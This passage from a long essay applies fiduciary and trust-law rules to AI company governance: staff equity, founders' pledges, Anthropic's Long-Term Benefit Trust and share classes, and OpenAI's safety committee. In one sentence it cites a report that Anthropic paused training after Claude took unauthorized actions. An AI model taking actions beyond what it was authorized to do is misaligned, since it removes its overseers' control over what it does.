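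The premise about capital is the strongest. OpenAI received $130 million in donations, while Anthropic's costs were about $34 billion in nine months, based on its revenue and operating loss. Donations won't cover costs that large. However, some of that money pays for serving customers, and the cost of staying at the frontier depends on how fast the whole industry moves. Limiting that pace, which Amodei himself wants, might make careful research cheaper.

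The argument has to show that investors need the return they are getting, not just that they want it. In *Profit or Purpose?*, the economist Luigi Zingales points out that OpenAI had been raising plenty of money under the hundredfold cap. He also asks why new investors wanted to remove the nonprofit's control. By his reasoning, that control would cost them money only when a decision was very profitable but bad for humanity, which is when the public would want the nonprofit to keep control. His co-host, Bethany McLean, replies that OpenAI had lost its early lead and that its $300 billion valuation could drop to zero if it fell further behind. That is a fair reason for investors to demand better terms as the risk grows, but it doesn't show how much better those terms should be, and it has no bearing on whether the people in charge should get shares.

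The argument depends mostly on the last premise, about rivals. McLean thinks the effect on AI would be "a blip" if OpenAI disappeared. Fried and Reiter likewise expect unguarded companies to rush into any profitable opportunities a guarded one gives up.

A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, uses rough numbers to compare Anthropic joining the race to develop AI with staying out. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first, taking part raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. But if its presence also makes everybody hurry, and this lowers both figures by ten percentage points, the overall chance falls to about 57%, and it would be better for Anthropic to stay out. The two choices are equally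 good if the added haste lowers both figures by just under seven points.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection without the numbers, arguing that a company that races for the lead induces others to race too. Amodei would answer that Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful and so raises the 60%. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger. The 20-point gap also depends on founders' estimates of their own virtue, and founders who thought they would be as careless as their competitors would presumably not make this argument.

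Even if every premise is true, the argument has no obvious limit. It could also justify removing a profit cap, buying electricity from the chief executive's company or releasing a model early to impress investors. The people who judge what is necessary also stand to gain from their decision. And the argument gets stronger as competition gets fiercer, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

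The directors in *Regal* acted out of necessity but still lost their profit because they had not asked the shareholders first. A trustee who believes a private gain is necessary has a reason to ask for permission, but still has to get it. An AI company could ask a court or an attorney general to approve a particular return, and show its costs, the terms investors had offered and the alternatives it had tried. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This sets a limit, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached that limit.

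### When caution might cost money

The necessity argument also predicts that a careful company, once it has the money, will behave differently from its rivals when caution is expensive.

OpenAI's board tested this in 2023, perhaps unintentionally, when it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid. According to Fried and Reiter, the safety mission was apparently part of the reason. Most of the employees threatened to leave, Altman came back within days, and all but one of the original directors eventually left. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his return to an irreplaceable workforce and Microsoft. It describes the episode as a possible case of "amoral drift", a term from Zingales and the economist Oliver Hart for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal limits.

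Fried and Reiter argue that the episode shows that people who guard a mission can also do too much. They compare it with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, on its social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it let the licensee keep selling the ice cream there indefinitely. At OpenAI, some of the most safety-minded researchers left to start possible competitors. These are only two cases, and one does not involve AI, but they are a warning that a board can sacrifice investors' money and still set back its own mission.

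Anthropic's decisions to pause or delay training are more recent tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported one pause in September. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it.

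Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

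The training delay may have one of the smallest effects of these steps, though it sounds like the biggest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is delayed. They expected the 14-day wait to have a much larger effect. If Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over more of the research, they estimated that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

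The delay may not have cost shareholders anything either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, since other news also moves prices, including that weekend's rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption. But if investors like visible caution, the delay served both the company's interest and its duty, so it is little evidence of what the company would do when the two conflict. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the computers for later stages of training.

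The pause on releases is better evidence of restraint, because a company can't earn money from a model it doesn't sell. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, saying that Anthropic was right to make some costly choices but did not make the sacrifice in other cases.

Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, reached a much harsher conclusion on the day Anthropic went public. It compared how Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are set up with how they behave, and found that all three, despite their different legal forms, end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the report's announcement, adds that structures meant to balance commercial and wider responsibilities "cannot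 withstand financial pressure". Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, although they also give activist shareholders new ways to intervene.

"Any" is probably too strong, given the paused releases. Outsiders also see only some of the decisions, and a company that quietly drops a profitable but risky plan may leave no public record. Still, the similarity between the three companies suggests that a special legal form does little by itself to change behaviour. It also fits the claim that every developer has to satisfy investors to stay at the frontier. But the similarity weakens the necessity argument, because there is less reason to want a careful company at the frontier if it has to behave like the others to stay there.

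Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, similarly wrote in an article quoted by TIME that even if everyone meant well, self-regulation would end up unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

OpenAI's own listing could provide a clearer test. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI would then have to say which safety commitments it wanted to loosen and how much money it expected to raise by doing so.

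## Staff equity

AI companies pay their people partly in staff equity, meaning shares, options and similar rights that gain value as the company does. Thousands of people hold it, from chief executives to recent recruits, and most have never made a decision on humanity's behalf. How the no-conflict and no-profit rules apply to each holder depends on what that person decides and for whom.

### Who owes loyalty, and to whom

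Under Delaware law, directors and senior officers are fiduciaries who owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders. At a public benefit corporation (PBC), the directors must also balance profit against the public benefit. An ordinary engineer has a narrower duty. American law generally treats employees as agents of their employer, so an engineer may not sell the company's code or take a bribe from a supplier.

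In English law, an employee's fiduciary duties depend more on what the employee controls. In *Nottingham University v Fishel* (2000), the scientific director of a university's fertility clinic earned money at clinics abroad without the university's permission. The judge held that he had broken his contract but owed no fiduciary duty over the work he did himself. He did owe one when he sent junior embryologists to those clinics and collected fees for their work, because he directed them on the university's behalf, and he had to hand over that part of the profit. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes code to a specification would owe very little fiduciary loyalty, while a manager who decides whether a model has passed its safety tests would owe a lot.

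Even a manager owes the duty of loyalty to the company, not to the public. If Daniel holds a house in trust for Mia and hires a letting agent, the agent works for Daniel. In *Barnes v Addy* (1874), two solicitors had drawn up the papers that put a family's money in the hands of a man who then lost it. The court held that people who help a trustee aren't liable to the beneficiaries unless they receive trust property or knowingly take part in the trustee's dishonesty. An engineer therefore breaks neither the no-conflict rule nor the no-profit rule by keeping shares that her employer gave her knowing what they were.

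A company makes decisions only through people, so the comparison with a trustee has to cover them too. If Daniel could let his brother decide whether to sell Mia's house, and the brother could then buy it, the no-conflict rule would not protect her. Likewise, anyone who takes over a steward's decision about releases or safety should also take on the steward's duty, whatever their job title. At Anthropic, that person has sometimes been a founder. In 2024 the company put Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, in charge of applying its safety policy.

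### How the law pays trustees

English trustees traditionally worked unpaid. In *Robinson v Pett* (1734), the court refused to pay an executor for his time, because trustees could otherwise load an estate with charges until little was left. The settlor could allow a fee in the trust's terms, and a court could award one, but other trustees got only their expenses. This arrangement suited family friends with time to spare but not the banks and lawyers who managed trusts for a living.

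American states began to allow trustees to charge fees in the nineteenth century, and England's Trustee Act 2000 lets most professional trustees take reasonable pay if the trust's terms don't mention pay. West Virginia's version of the trust code makes an exception for reasonable pay only if the pay is fair to the beneficiaries. That condition matters for staff equity, because pay can be fair in amount and still give a trustee a reason to act against the beneficiaries.

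Suppose Daniel gets a flat fee of $5,000 a year, so nothing he does with the house changes his fee. Many American banks instead charge around 1% of the trust's value each year. If Daniel were paid that way, he would have a small conflict of interest, because every dollar he spent on Mia's schooling would shrink his fee. But Mia mostly wants the trust to grow, and his fee would grow with it.

Now suppose Ruth had left a forest in trust to keep it wild, and the trustee's pay was a share of all timber sales. His pay would give him a reason to protect the trees from fire and disease, but also a reason to cut them down. An AI company's share price is related to humanity's interests in a similar way. It may rise because a model helps cure a disease, or because the company released the model before finishing the tests.

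The value of equity also has no built-in limit. When Anthropic listed on the stock market, its staff held options with an average exercise price of $2.91 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). An employee with options on 100,000 shares at that price could buy the shares for $291,000, and they would be worth $8.3 million at the offering price of $83.

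A court would probably judge whether her pay was reasonable by what both sides knew when they agreed on it, so the later rise wouldn't make the grant excessive. But that only answers whether she may keep the gain. If she also helps to decide on releases, she makes those decisions while about $8 million of her wealth depends on the share price.

### What staff have at stake

At the offering price in November 2026, Anthropic's staff held equity worth an estimated $232 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, calculates that this is about $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. The total is the $83 offering price multiplied by the sum of 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*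 (2026) notes that the units had not yet met that condition and that exercising all the options would cost staff about $5.2 billion. However, the total excludes any shares that staff already owned.

The average is also far from typical. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million, so about half the staff may have less than $10 million. According to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder has about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, that is almost $20 billion.

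Suppose the company delays a model for safety reasons and its share price falls by 2%.

| Holder | Stake | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with a smaller stake | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Average employee | $44 million | $880,000 |
| Early hire | $100 million | $2 million |
| Founder | $19.9 billion | $398 million |

In August, Anthropic was offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one grade of software engineer, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). The average holder would therefore lose more than two years' salary.

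The price may not fall. On these figures, the 7% rise that Nolan reported after Anthropic announced its training delay would have been worth about $3 million to the average holder. But the no-conflict rule applies whichever way the price moves, because it is enough that someone with this much at stake might well be reluctant to approve a delay.

Staff can't sell all their stock at once. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the number of shares that can be sold by 2 February at about 1.6 billion, including some that belong to investors. Three of the dates when more shares become available fall between 5 January and 2 February. Around the same time, Anthropic will be deciding whether to extend its training delay.

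Anthropic's founders have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, while most other holders wait up to 180 days, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). But each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering itself, for $280 million, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports. That was about 1.4% of their holdings.

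OpenAI has not listed its shares, but it has let staff sell some privately. About 600 of them sold $6.6 billion worth in October 2025, according to the Chinese business site 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Around 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest received about $8.3 million on average. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in August 2026. Together with a $1.5 billion sale in 2024, these sales total about $15 billion. Sellers received this money in cash, so it can't be compared directly with the paper value of Anthropic's awards.

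### The case against staff equity

The argument that staff equity breaches the duty of loyalty runs as follows:

1. The people who decide how an AI company trains, tests and releases its models hold that power in trust for humanity.
2. Without permission from someone entitled to speak for the beneficiaries, a trustee may not keep a gain from the office, or make decisions in which personal interest might conflict with duty.
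3. Staff equity is a gain from the office, and it grows with the share price.
4. Some decisions that are good for humanity, such as delaying a risky model, could lower the share price.
5. Nobody entitled to speak for humanity has permitted these people to hold equity.
6. So they breach their duty by keeping it, and by making such decisions while they hold it.

Premise 1 is mostly a moral claim, since the law does not require Anthropic's and DeepMind's staff to carry out any such trust. People who accept the premise can still defend staff equity in several ways.

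Staff can say that their equity is authorized and disclosed, since the company granted it and investors could read about it in the prospectus before they bought. That fully answers a complaint from the company or its stockholders, but not one from the public, because the company can't give permission on the public's behalf. A better defence is that equity is pay, and trustees may take reasonable pay without asking anyone. But the pay must be fair to the beneficiaries. If a trustee manages a forest for people who want to keep it, a share of the timber sales would not be fair pay.

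Companies also argue that they can't hire good people without equity. 36氪 describes OpenAI's share sales as partly a defence against Meta and others, which were offering packages of over $100 million. Anthropic could not easily have paid in cash instead. Paying each employee $44 million over five years would have cost about $47 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate.

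The need to attract staff is a strong reason to give engineers equity but a weak reason to give it to the people who decide on safety, because there are few enough of them to pay in cash. Paying a hundred decision-makers a fixed $5 million a year each would cost $500 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Some qualified people will also work without shares, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already do.

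Equity may even attract people who care more about the stock than about safety. Fore reports that Anthropic now asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up on AI for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote that they had answered honestly, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". Most candidates can guess which answer the company wants, so the question probably identifies only those who answer frankly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that former employees said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

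Another defence is that equity ties staff to the company's long-term survival, so they have good reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin it. There is some truth in this. An option with an exercise price of $2.91 behaves almost like a share when the stock trades near $83, so its holder loses a lot if the price falls. (Options that are barely worth using are the riskier kind, and they are closer to what the studies of executive pay had in mind.)

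Shares tie staff to the company's future only until they sell them. Most of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell within months, while the harm from a model could take years to appear. Early sales therefore weaken the claim that shares make people patient. They do have one advantage for the public, because somebody with $280 million in the bank can more easily vote for a decision that lowers the value of their remaining shares.

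The last defence is that a catastrophe would hurt shareholders too. The main problem with this defence is limited liability, which caps every shareholder's loss, like a founder's, at the value of the shares. Suppose delaying a model's release would certainly cost a shareholder 2% of her stake, while releasing it now would avoid that loss but risk a catastrophe that made her shares worthless. If she cared only about the expected value of her shares, she would prefer to release the model unless the risk was above 2%. It would be appalling to expose humanity to a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe to save her $880,000. She would accept even higher risks if the catastrophe hurt other people but the company survived.

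She would also care about her own life and her family's, which is a powerful reason for caution. But she would have that reason even without shares, and owning them only adds a reason to take the risk.

### The staff revolt of November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value at the start of the year. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors left.

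The obvious explanation is money. The sale could hardly have gone ahead at that price if the company was falling apart, so staff who expected to become rich in a few weeks had a strong reason to want Altman back. Microsoft also said publicly that it would match their pay, which meant they would lose much less money by leaving, though it was unclear whether the offer would cover the value of their OpenAI shares.

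The board's conduct is another explanation. It told staff almost nothing about why it had acted, so even people who cared only about the mission had little reason to support it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal, but then said he regretted his part in it and signed the letter. Others may have signed out of affection for Altman, or because nearly all their colleagues had. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that some employees feared retaliation if he returned.

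The signatures can't show which explanation is right, because almost everybody signed. Money would look like the main cause if people with valuable shares had signed and people without them had refused. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size that year, so many signers had probably joined too recently to sell any shares, which counts slightly against the simplest version of the share-sale explanation. But they still held equity that depended on the company's survival.

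The letter is a better clue to how the staff saw their duty. According to the signers, the directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A trustee for humanity could say that and be right, just as Daniel might be right to close Mia's failing shop. The staff treated the statement as proof that the board was unfit. They may sincerely have believed that the mission needed the company, but people with shares in the company would also find that easiest to believe.

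Nearly all the signers were free to resign for any reason, so the revolt was no breach of trust. It matters because people with no duty to the public overturned a decision by people who had one. Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of that power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads this as allowing them to join the founders in overruling the LTBT. One engineer's stake would hardly affect such a vote, but 5,000 stakes that all gain from the same outcome might decide it.

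### Altman without shares

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. He had a small indirect interest through an investment fund run by his former employer, Y Combinator. Still, he seems to have made a real sacrifice, because Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion three years later, and Altman could presumably have had a large one too.

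Altman seems to have held no equity in OpenAI partly for practical reasons. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it adopted a modest no-conflict rule. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the for-profit arm, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman has said that he took no shares because most of the board had to be free of them. Holding none allowed him to sit on the board and vote on everything.

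That rule counted a stake in OpenAI as a conflict, but not a stake in a company that sold things to it. Altman satisfied the rule while holding large investments in other companies that did business with OpenAI, and he could reassure Congress by saying he held no shares in OpenAI. A trust court would ask about all his interests, and would find that he had given up the most visible one but kept others that could affect his judgment just as much.

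Altman might also have received shares later. OpenAI's board discussed giving him some in 2024, though it said it had made no decision. A trustee who expects to be given part of the trust property next year has much the same conflict as one who owns it now. Altman acted loyally in giving up a gain that the no-profit rule would forbid, but a trustee would also have had to deal with the other investments and rule out taking shares in future.

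### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's founders hold equity but have each pledged to give away 80% of it. At the offering price, the pledges were worth about $112 billion. The company describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reports, so nobody could sue a founder who withdrew a pledge.

A fiduciary must account for a profit even if he later gives it away. If Daniel gave the rent from Mia's house to a charity, he would still owe her the rent. The founders have a better answer than Daniel, because their beneficiaries are supposed to be everybody. If a court ordered them to hand their gains to humanity, the money would presumably go to something like a charity, which is where they say they will send it.

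The founders' pledge differs from a debt, because people who owe money don't normally choose how their creditor spends it. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the founders will decide which causes to support, when to pay, and whether to use a charity, a foundation of their own or a fund that lets them advise on grants. Control over $112 billion is worth a great deal to anyone with strong views about the world, even someone who never spends any of it on himself. The pledged shares therefore still count as the founders' profit under the no-profit rule. They would stop counting if the founders gave them irrevocably to independent trustees and had no say over the recipients.

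The pledge does more to reduce the conflict of interest, though not enough to remove it. Each founder would keep about $4 billion, so a 2% fall in the share price would cost each of them $80 million. The 80% they pledged also gives a generous founder a reason to want a high share price, because there would be more to give away. Roughly half of Anthropic's staff have the same reason, having joined its donation programme, in which the company matches some gifts three for one. An employee who pledged $10 million of shares with a full match would send $40 million to charity, so a 2% fall would cost her causes $800,000, which a selfless person can find harder to ignore than a loss of her own.

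Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that people at the forefront of AI's boom should be "willing to give away both their wealth and their power", as quoted by Fore. The pledge covers the wealth, but a founder who gives away as much as 98% of the shares he held at the listing can still help direct the special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. For a steward, giving away power may matter more than giving away wealth.

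### Other ways to pay people

Fixed pay is closest to the traditional trustee's fee, and it can be high. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was purely a nonprofit and had no shares to offer. Staff on fixed pay would still want the company to survive so they could keep their jobs, but a 2% fall in its value would cost them nothing. The company has to pay them in cash, which is a serious problem for a young company and a much smaller one for Anthropic today.

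If staff had to hold their shares for ten years, they would have less reason to be impatient, because they would have to think about harms that took years to appear. But their conflict of interest would also last ten years, since every delay to a model could still reduce what they earned from their shares. Anthropic has also considered making ordinary employees sell only through trading plans fixed in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such plans make it hard to time a sale using inside knowledge, but they don't reduce anyone's interest in a high share price.

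A cap on gains works better than either of these for people who are already rich. Suppose Anthropic limited each person's equity to $10 million and gave the rest to the public. The average employee, with $44 million before the cap, would lose money only if the price fell by more than 77%. She would still want the company to survive but would gain nothing from a rise in the price. Employees with less than $10 million in equity would still have the full incentive to push the price up. The cap would also have to be hard to remove. OpenAI's old limits on returns lasted only about six years.

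A company could instead let most staff hold equity and bar only those in safety roles. This would cost little, and willingness to accept fixed pay is a more convincing sign of commitment than a good interview answer. The rule would fail if people moved in and out of these roles, since someone who expected to rejoin a product team next year, with shares, would have an obvious reason to avoid disagreements. It would also achieve little if a founder with $20 billion of stock could overrule the safety staff.

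### Which staff could keep their shares

Under current law, staff at these companies can generally keep equity that their employer has properly granted. Holding staff to the rules that bind trustees would greatly change the position of some and barely affect others.

Directors and senior officers, including founders who hold either post, would be subject to both rules. Under the no-profit rule, they could take reasonable fixed pay but would need permission from a court or another independent representative of the public to keep gains from equity. Founders have a fair claim to some return on the money and work they put into the company before it was worth much, which a court could allow for. Nearly every important decision affects the share price, so a strict no-conflict rule would bar them from making such decisions while they held shares, leaving nobody to run the company. A better rule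 would let them handle ordinary business under review but exclude them from decisions about safety until they had disposed of their shares.

Employees who decide on releases or safety should be under the same ban on conflicts, even if the law regards them as ordinary staff. They would have to give up their equity and any promised equity before taking the role. The no-profit rule would be less strict for them than for a director. They could keep what they had earned in earlier engineering jobs, since that gain didn't come from the role, but not new shares granted for making these decisions.

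Other engineers could keep their shares under both rules, because they make no decisions on the public's behalf and the employer they owe loyalty to chose to pay them in shares. A problem arises when a company gives them a collective vote over the people meant to protect the public. Engineers are entitled to vote for whatever makes them richer, so a steward that took the comparison seriously would not let their vote override a safety decision.

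## Giving control to people with no financial stake

Suppose Ruth trusts Daniel to look after the house but suspects he might want it for himself. In her will, she could give her sister Clare, who gets nothing from the trust, the power to dismiss and replace him. Lawyers call a person like Clare a protector. Clare has no reason to tolerate a bad sale, so Mia no longer has to rely on Daniel's conscience. But this works only if Clare finds out about the sale in time and Daniel can't take her power away.

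Anthropic and OpenAI both use a version of this arrangement, giving some of the most important powers to people who are not supposed to gain financially from the company's success. Neither has tried to remove the financial interests of everyone who runs the company.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it noted that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. The public may bear much of the risk from AI but has none of these powers. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", a group of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It hoped they would give its leaders a reason to check new models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival then got to market first.

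The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits. This share elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of the four seats needs an additional approval, as Zinner (2026) explains from the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trustees get no shares but earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg and Pau (2026) in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. That is a lot for a part-time role, but it doesn't depend on the share price.

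Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. The trustees now elect their own successors, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, but it cannot veto their choices. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. So the trustees' control, which is meant to keep financial interests in check, also allows a founder with about $20 billion of stock to serve on the committee.

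A trustee who is barred from holding equity may still hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of this job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a trustee who wants an executive post has a reason to please the executives, and such posts usually come with shares. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would mostly solve this, though the company would occasionally lose a good hire.

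The trustees also have less power than "controls the board" suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its filing, denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, give advice and often attend board meetings. Bilanz reports that they can block important decisions under undisclosed provisions. The pseudonymous writer loops read the charter Anthropic had before it listed and found only a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). If loops is right, trustees who object to a plan have to stop it through the directors they elected.

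For part of 2026 they might have struggled to do so. In early October, according to loops, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, including Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, and under Delaware law his stock probably wouldn't have counted as one. For over four months the trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board but had not done so. A careful search can easily take that long, but a founder had the deciding vote in the meantime.

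### What the founders and staff can override

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | LTBT | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | No |
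| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders own roughly a tenth of the company, but their single Class F share decides almost every general vote, including the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to cast it, so any four of them can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class T has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

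The founders can't use Class F to elect the trust's four directors. To end the trustees' majority, they would have to change the trust itself. In 2023, Anthropic expected that most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. But it also created "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power.

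Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT presumably refers to a provision of this kind. On the cover page of its October filing, Anthropic says only that the employees' shares vote on "certain limited matters", which doesn't confirm the claim. In the earlier charter, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent.

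The claim is still plausible. A 50.1% vote isn't a supermajority, so the founders would need help to use a failsafe, and the employees' shares could provide it. But the employees' vote might equally be meant to restrain the founders, if changing the trust now requires both groups to agree. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older charter under which a vote of 85% of the general voting power was one way to change the trust's provisions. If that rule still applied, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes on top of their own share.

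Anthropic has a reasonable argument for a failsafe. The trustees choose their own successors, so a bad group could stay in office indefinitely, and Anthropic calls the whole structure an experiment. But the people who can use the failsafe are largely those whose financial interests the trust is supposed to check. If Daniel and his brother could vote to dismiss Clare, she would hesitate to object to the sale. Trust law usually gives a court the power to remove a trustee. Anthropic could do the same, or require an attorney general's consent, and still be able to correct a mistake.

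A second unpublished contract might also limit the trustees. The charter that loops read refers to a voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined. It could require the trustees to choose directors in a particular way, or it could be harmless. Publishing both agreements would settle these questions without revealing anything about how to build a dangerous model.

### Whether the trustees' directors may own shares

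Anthropic promises that its trustees will be financially disinterested, but neither its 2023 announcement nor the cover page of its filing extends that promise to the directors the trustees elect. Nothing in those documents prevents trustees who own no shares from electing a director who owns many. Delaware law allows directors to own shares, and most large listed companies pay their outside directors partly in stock.

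This gap is serious because the directors, not the trustees, supervise the people who decide on releases. Suppose the trustees, who own no shares, elect a director to protect the public, and the company pays her $300,000 a year in shares. After five years at a steady price she holds $1.5 million, and a delay that lowers the price by 2% costs her $30,000. That is trivial compared with a founder's loss of nearly $400 million, and many courts would expect her to ignore it. But if she joined before the company's value rose twentyfold, she could have $30 million at stake.

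Anthropic could fix this cheaply by paying those four directors in cash. It could start with its board's safety and risk committee, whose two members in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, were both directors elected by the trust.

### OpenAI's safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than the LTBT because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them all. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained terms on how the two boards should handle safety.

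OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can stop the company from releasing a model. Some of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, though the chair can attend its meetings as an observer.

The mission-only duty solves one problem with the overlapping boards, because a director who sits on both now has the same safety duty on each. But it does not reduce the conflict from the director's outside investments.

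The rule on separate directors achieves less. Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors sit solely on the nonprofit's board. If replacing OpenAI Group's board takes a majority of six, at least four directors would have to vote to replace a board they serve on. They might do so in an emergency, but it would be uncomfortable for them.

The committee is therefore the more important safeguard, and it seems to have used its power. Its chair has testified that it formally delayed models twice, and a company that planned to ignore the committee would be unlikely to have allowed even one delay. But the two delays are hard to interpret without knowing how many models the committee examined, how long the delays lasted and what changed as a result. The committee may also have more influence than the two delays suggest, because engineers who expect a strict review have a reason to fix problems beforehand.

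Critics question whether the committee has enough staff and what part it played before the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The staffing complaint matters even if the committee did everything right in July, because a committee without its own experts has to rely on tests designed and run by OpenAI employees, most of whom have equity in the company. Delaware has opened an inquiry. That doesn't establish fault, but officials can demand records that critics can't get.

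### Judging the two designs

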